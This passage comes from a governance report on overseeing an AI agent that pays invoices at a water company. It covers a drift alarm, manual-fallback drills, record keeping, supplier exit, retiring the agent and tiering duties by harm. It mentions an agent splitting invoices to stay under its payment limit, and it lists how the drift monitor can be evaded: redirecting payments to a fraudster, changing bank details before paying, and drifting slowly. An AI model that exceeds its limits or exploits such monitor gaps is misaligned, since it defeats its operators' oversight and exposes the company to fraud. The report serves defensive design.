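A divergence of 0.063 is far too large to be chance. If the agent's behaviour had not changed and its actions were independent, a day's 10,000 actions would almost never produce a divergence above 0.001. But an agent's actions come in batches, and a normal month-end may bring a rush of payments, so the divergence can go higher without a change in its behaviour. The company should calculate the divergence for its own ordinary weeks and set the alarm a little above the highest value. If a busy month-end reached 0.015, the company might set the alarm at 0.02.

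The alarm shows that the mix has changed, but not why. The agent may be buying parts after a flood, paying invoices twice or splitting large invoices to stay under its limit. The agent's owner should look at a sample of the new payments, starting with the largest and those to new accounts.

*Governing What You Cannot Observe* (Marín and Chaudhary, 2026) proposes using this measure to monitor agents whose behaviour shifts while they remain fully authorised. In its design, software can tighten an agent's limits automatically but never relax them. At the water company, an alarm could lower the payment limit at once, and a person would have to raise it again. This is a sensible default, though repeated false alarms could leave the agent unable to do its job.

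The calculation misses several dangerous changes:

- **The same mix with different content.** If the agent still makes 100 payments a day but sends them all to a fraudster, the divergence is zero.
- **An action that stops.** If payments fall from 1% to nothing and reads rise to 91%, the divergence is only 0.010, too low to trigger an alarm set at 0.02.
- **Slow change.** If the same shift from 1% to 5% payments took 20 weeks and the company compared each week with the one before, no weekly value would exceed 0.0003. The company should compare each week with a baseline that a person approved.
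- **Harmful sequences.** The agent might change a supplier's bank details and then pay the new account, without altering the share of writes or payments.

The formula also fails when the agent does something it has never done before, because the old share is zero. A new type of action should be enough to trigger an alert.

Marín and Chaudhary address some of these gaps with separate checks for suspicious sequences and for unequal treatment of groups. They have built the software but left measuring its performance for later work, so nobody knows how many harmful changes it would catch. The divergence gives the water company an alarm that takes few resources to run, for use alongside payment limits and checks on individual payments.

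### Practising without the agent

Twice a year, the company should withdraw the agent's credentials for a day and have people do the urgent work by hand. Each drill would take about 25 staff hours for the day's 300 urgent jobs and 15 for planning and review.

Staff turnover makes regular practice important. If one clerk in five leaves each year, only about a third of the clerks who did the work before the agent arrived will remain after five years. IMDA warns that agents may also take over the entry-level tasks that new staff learn the job from.

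Water utilities already run similar exercises. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) scheduled a two-hour national drill for 8 July 2026, in which utilities would cope without internet or telephone services. They could practise manual operation or join a discussion-based exercise. A discussion costs less and is a good way to begin, but it will not reveal practical problems such as a clerk's expired bank login.

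The operations manager should use the bank's and cloud provider's records to measure the time between the order to stop and the agent's last action. The manager should also record the share of urgent jobs that people finish. If they finish only 180 of 300, the fallback is not ready, and the company should add trained staff or give the agent less of the work.

The company should also decide in advance when it would switch to the fallback for real. CISA recommends setting performance and safety thresholds at which operators return to systems without AI. Without a threshold, managers may keep hoping that a failing agent will recover.

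### Keeping records readable

In England and Wales, people normally have six years to sue for breach of contract, or twelve if the contract is a deed. A claim may start near the end of that period and take months to reach the company, so seven years is a reasonable minimum for keeping most records, and thirteen for those connected to deeds. Storing seven years of logs would cost only about £100 a month, even if they include everything the model read.

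A log can become useless if the records needed to interpret it are lost. An investigator in 2033 may find that "batch 212" approved a payment but have no list of batches and no record of who was finance director at the time. The company therefore has to keep its old policies, staff roles and lists of codes with the logs, in formats that common software can open. It should delete customers' details once they are unlikely to be needed for a claim, and stop deleting relevant records as soon as a dispute begins.

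Each month the internal auditor should try to trace 100 actions to the person who authorised them. A purely random sample would contain about one payment, because payments are 1% of the agent's actions. She might instead choose 50 payments, 40 writes and 10 reads, and report each type separately. If she can trace only 45 of the 50 payments, the agent is probably making about ten untraceable payments a day. Once a year, she should include some of the oldest records to check that people can still read them.

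### Leaving a supplier

The water company needs a separate exit plan for the AI laboratory, the software firm and the cloud provider, because it could lose any of them. Each plan should list what the company would need to take, including logs, the agent's memory, test cases and connections to other systems. The software firm's contract could require it to keep the agent running for six months after either side ends the agreement. The firm could also deposit its code with a third party that would release it if the firm went bankrupt, although the water company would still need someone to maintain it.

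A good plan can pay for itself before the company uses it. With a switching cost of £90,000, the software firm could raise its yearly price to almost £50,000 without losing the company's business. If preparation cut the switching cost to £30,000, the firm could charge only about £30,000 a year.

To test the plan, the procurement manager could once a year give a competitor's agent a week of old invoices, without any power to pay them, and compare the results. In one quick switch described in IMDA's framework, Dayos, which sells AI automation software, replaced its own IT ticketing system with an agent in 45 days and saved $121,000 a year in licence fees. The figures come from Dayos, which had the advantage of switching to its own product.

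CISA advises infrastructure operators to negotiate other terms, such as the right to disable AI features and notice when a vendor discovers that its AI may act inappropriately. The company can get these terms more easily if it negotiates before signing, when it doesn't yet depend on the supplier, or jointly with other water companies.

### Retiring the agent

The board's approval of the agent should expire after three years, like the agent's permissions. Before renewing its approval, the board should ask whether the company would buy the same agent today and whether a fixed script could now do the work with less risk.

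When the company does retire the agent, it should work in this order:

1. Use the register to find everything that depends on the agent, and tell the people responsible.
2. Suspend the agent for an hour, then a day, then a week, to discover dependencies that nobody recorded.
3. Finish, transfer or cancel any work it has scheduled or handed to others.
4. Withdraw its credentials and delete its code, timers and any settings that could restart it.
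5. Archive its logs, instructions and memory for as long as claims are possible.
6. Watch for attempts to use its old credentials for a year, because some jobs run only annually.

Deleting a retired agent's code matters because forgotten software can start again, as Knight Capital's did nine years after the firm stopped using it. The agent should stay in the register with its end date so that an investigator can still find out what it was.

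### What regulators have to sustain

Over the years, a regulator can lose control too. Suppose a water regulator supervises 50 companies and inspecting each company's agent takes 15 working days, or 750 days in total. Two inspectors with 200 inspection days a year each would visit every company about once every two years. If one left and the regulator did not replace her, the interval would double to almost four years, during which a company's agent might receive 15 quarterly updates. A multi-year levy on the companies would make the posts more secure than an annual budget would, and a third inspector would prevent one resignation from halving the team.

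Inspectors also need access to records that the water company doesn't hold. The regulator could require water companies to include a right of access in their contracts with software firms and AI laboratories. It should use that right every year, for example by asking for the release history of one model and timing the response. An unused right may turn out to depend on an employee who has left or a system the supplier has replaced.

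Rules need review dates because agents change quickly. IMDA updated its framework after four months, but most legislatures could not amend a statute that fast. A law could therefore require that an agent's actions be traceable and that there be a working way to stop it, and leave technical details to guidance that the regulator reviews every year.

A rule should stay in force until a new one replaces it, even if the legislature misses a review. Otherwise, households could lose a rule's protection because the legislature was busy, without anyone having decided to remove it. An agent's permission, by contrast, should lapse if nobody renews it, because the company can then fall back on manual work.

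### Is the programme worth its cost?

The eight duties would take about 500 hours a year. At £40 an hour, that costs £20,000, as much as the water company pays for the agent itself. If the agent does work that would otherwise cost £150,000, the company can easily afford this. If it saves only £15,000, the company should reduce the agent's powers until it needs fewer checks, or stop using it.

Preventing wrong payments would not justify the expense by itself, because they cost the company only £10,000 a year on average. The programme is worthwhile only if it also prevents rarer, larger losses, such as a deleted billing database or a household left without water. Nobody has reliable figures for how often these happen, so the board has to judge whether the programme is worth the expense.

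A small organisation, such as a village water supplier with four staff, cannot assign eight duties to different people, and its manager cannot credibly audit her own decisions. Neighbouring suppliers could audit one another, and customers of the same software firm could share the work of retesting. If 1,000 customers each spent 160 hours a year on their own retests, they would spend 160,000 hours in total. A shared test taking 5,000 hours, plus 10 hours per customer to check local permissions, would reduce the total to 15,000. An independent tester should choose the test cases, since the software firm has an interest in passing.

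Public help is available for some of this work. EPA (2025) recommends a multi-year plan of training and exercises for new and experienced staff, and the agency offers water utilities free discussion-based cyber exercises. US law already requires many water systems to assess their risks and prepare emergency plans. EPA (2024) provides cyber security guidance they can use for both, and a small utility could add its agent to its existing risk assessment and emergency plan instead of starting new documents.

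### Paperwork without control

A company could complete every form in this programme and still be unable to stop its agent. The finance manager might renew all 30 permissions in two minutes, or the head of IT might record a test as passed because the software firm said so. People whose bonuses depend on a measure also have a reason to improve the number without improving the control.

IMDA recommends tracking how often reviewers overrule an agent and how quickly they respond, because a low overrule rate or very fast responses may mean that they approve everything. But a low rate may also mean that the agent has improved. If managers set a target of overruling 5% of requests, reviewers can meet it by refusing harmless ones.

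Tests that use planted faults are harder to pass with paperwork alone. The internal auditor could start a harmless unregistered agent and count the days until somebody finds it. She could also ask to renew a permission the agent has never used, or change its mix of actions to see whether the drift alarm sounds. If a duty has not led anyone to refuse, withdraw or repair anything in two years, she should test it this way before the company spends more money on it.

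Some documents are still necessary. Without a register of agents, for example, nobody knows which ones to stop. The company can drop a form if no decision depends on it and no investigator would need it.

### Matching duties to the possible harm

Applying the full programme to every agent would waste money and encourage staff to hide small ones. Before introducing its ticketing agent, Dayos scored each type of request by how serious a mistake would be, whether the company could undo it, and whether a person could realistically check each step. The agent handles about 60% of requests, such as password resets, automatically, and a reviewer audits a sample of them every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent proposes a fix and an engineer approves it. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, which include security changes. Dayos gives no error rates, so its example shows that sorting requests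 this way is workable, but not how safe it is.

The pharmaceutical company MSD uses five levels of autonomy in a similar way. Simple agents get a quick review, while the most autonomous ones need software that enforces the company's rules as they run. The water company could use three levels:

| Possible harm | Example | Duties |
|---|---|---|
| Small and easy to undo | An agent that drafts internal summaries | Register entry, yearly renewal and a plan to retire it |
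| Loss of money, data or normal service | The agent that pays invoices and orders parts | The full programme |
| Injury or widespread loss of water | An agent that could change the chlorine dose | The full programme, an independent audit, more frequent drills and physical limits that no AI can alter |

For some tasks, extra duties are not enough. CISA and its partners advise that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for such equipment. The water company could let an agent suggest a chlorine dose, but a qualified operator should decide, and conventional controls should keep the dose within a safe range.

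An agent's level can change even if its software does not, for example when maintenance planners start scheduling repairs from its stock summary. The company should therefore reconsider the level whenever the agent gains a tool or another system starts relying on it. Managers also have a reason to underestimate the harm, because a lower level is cheaper, so the regulator should check a sample of the agents that companies classed as harmless.
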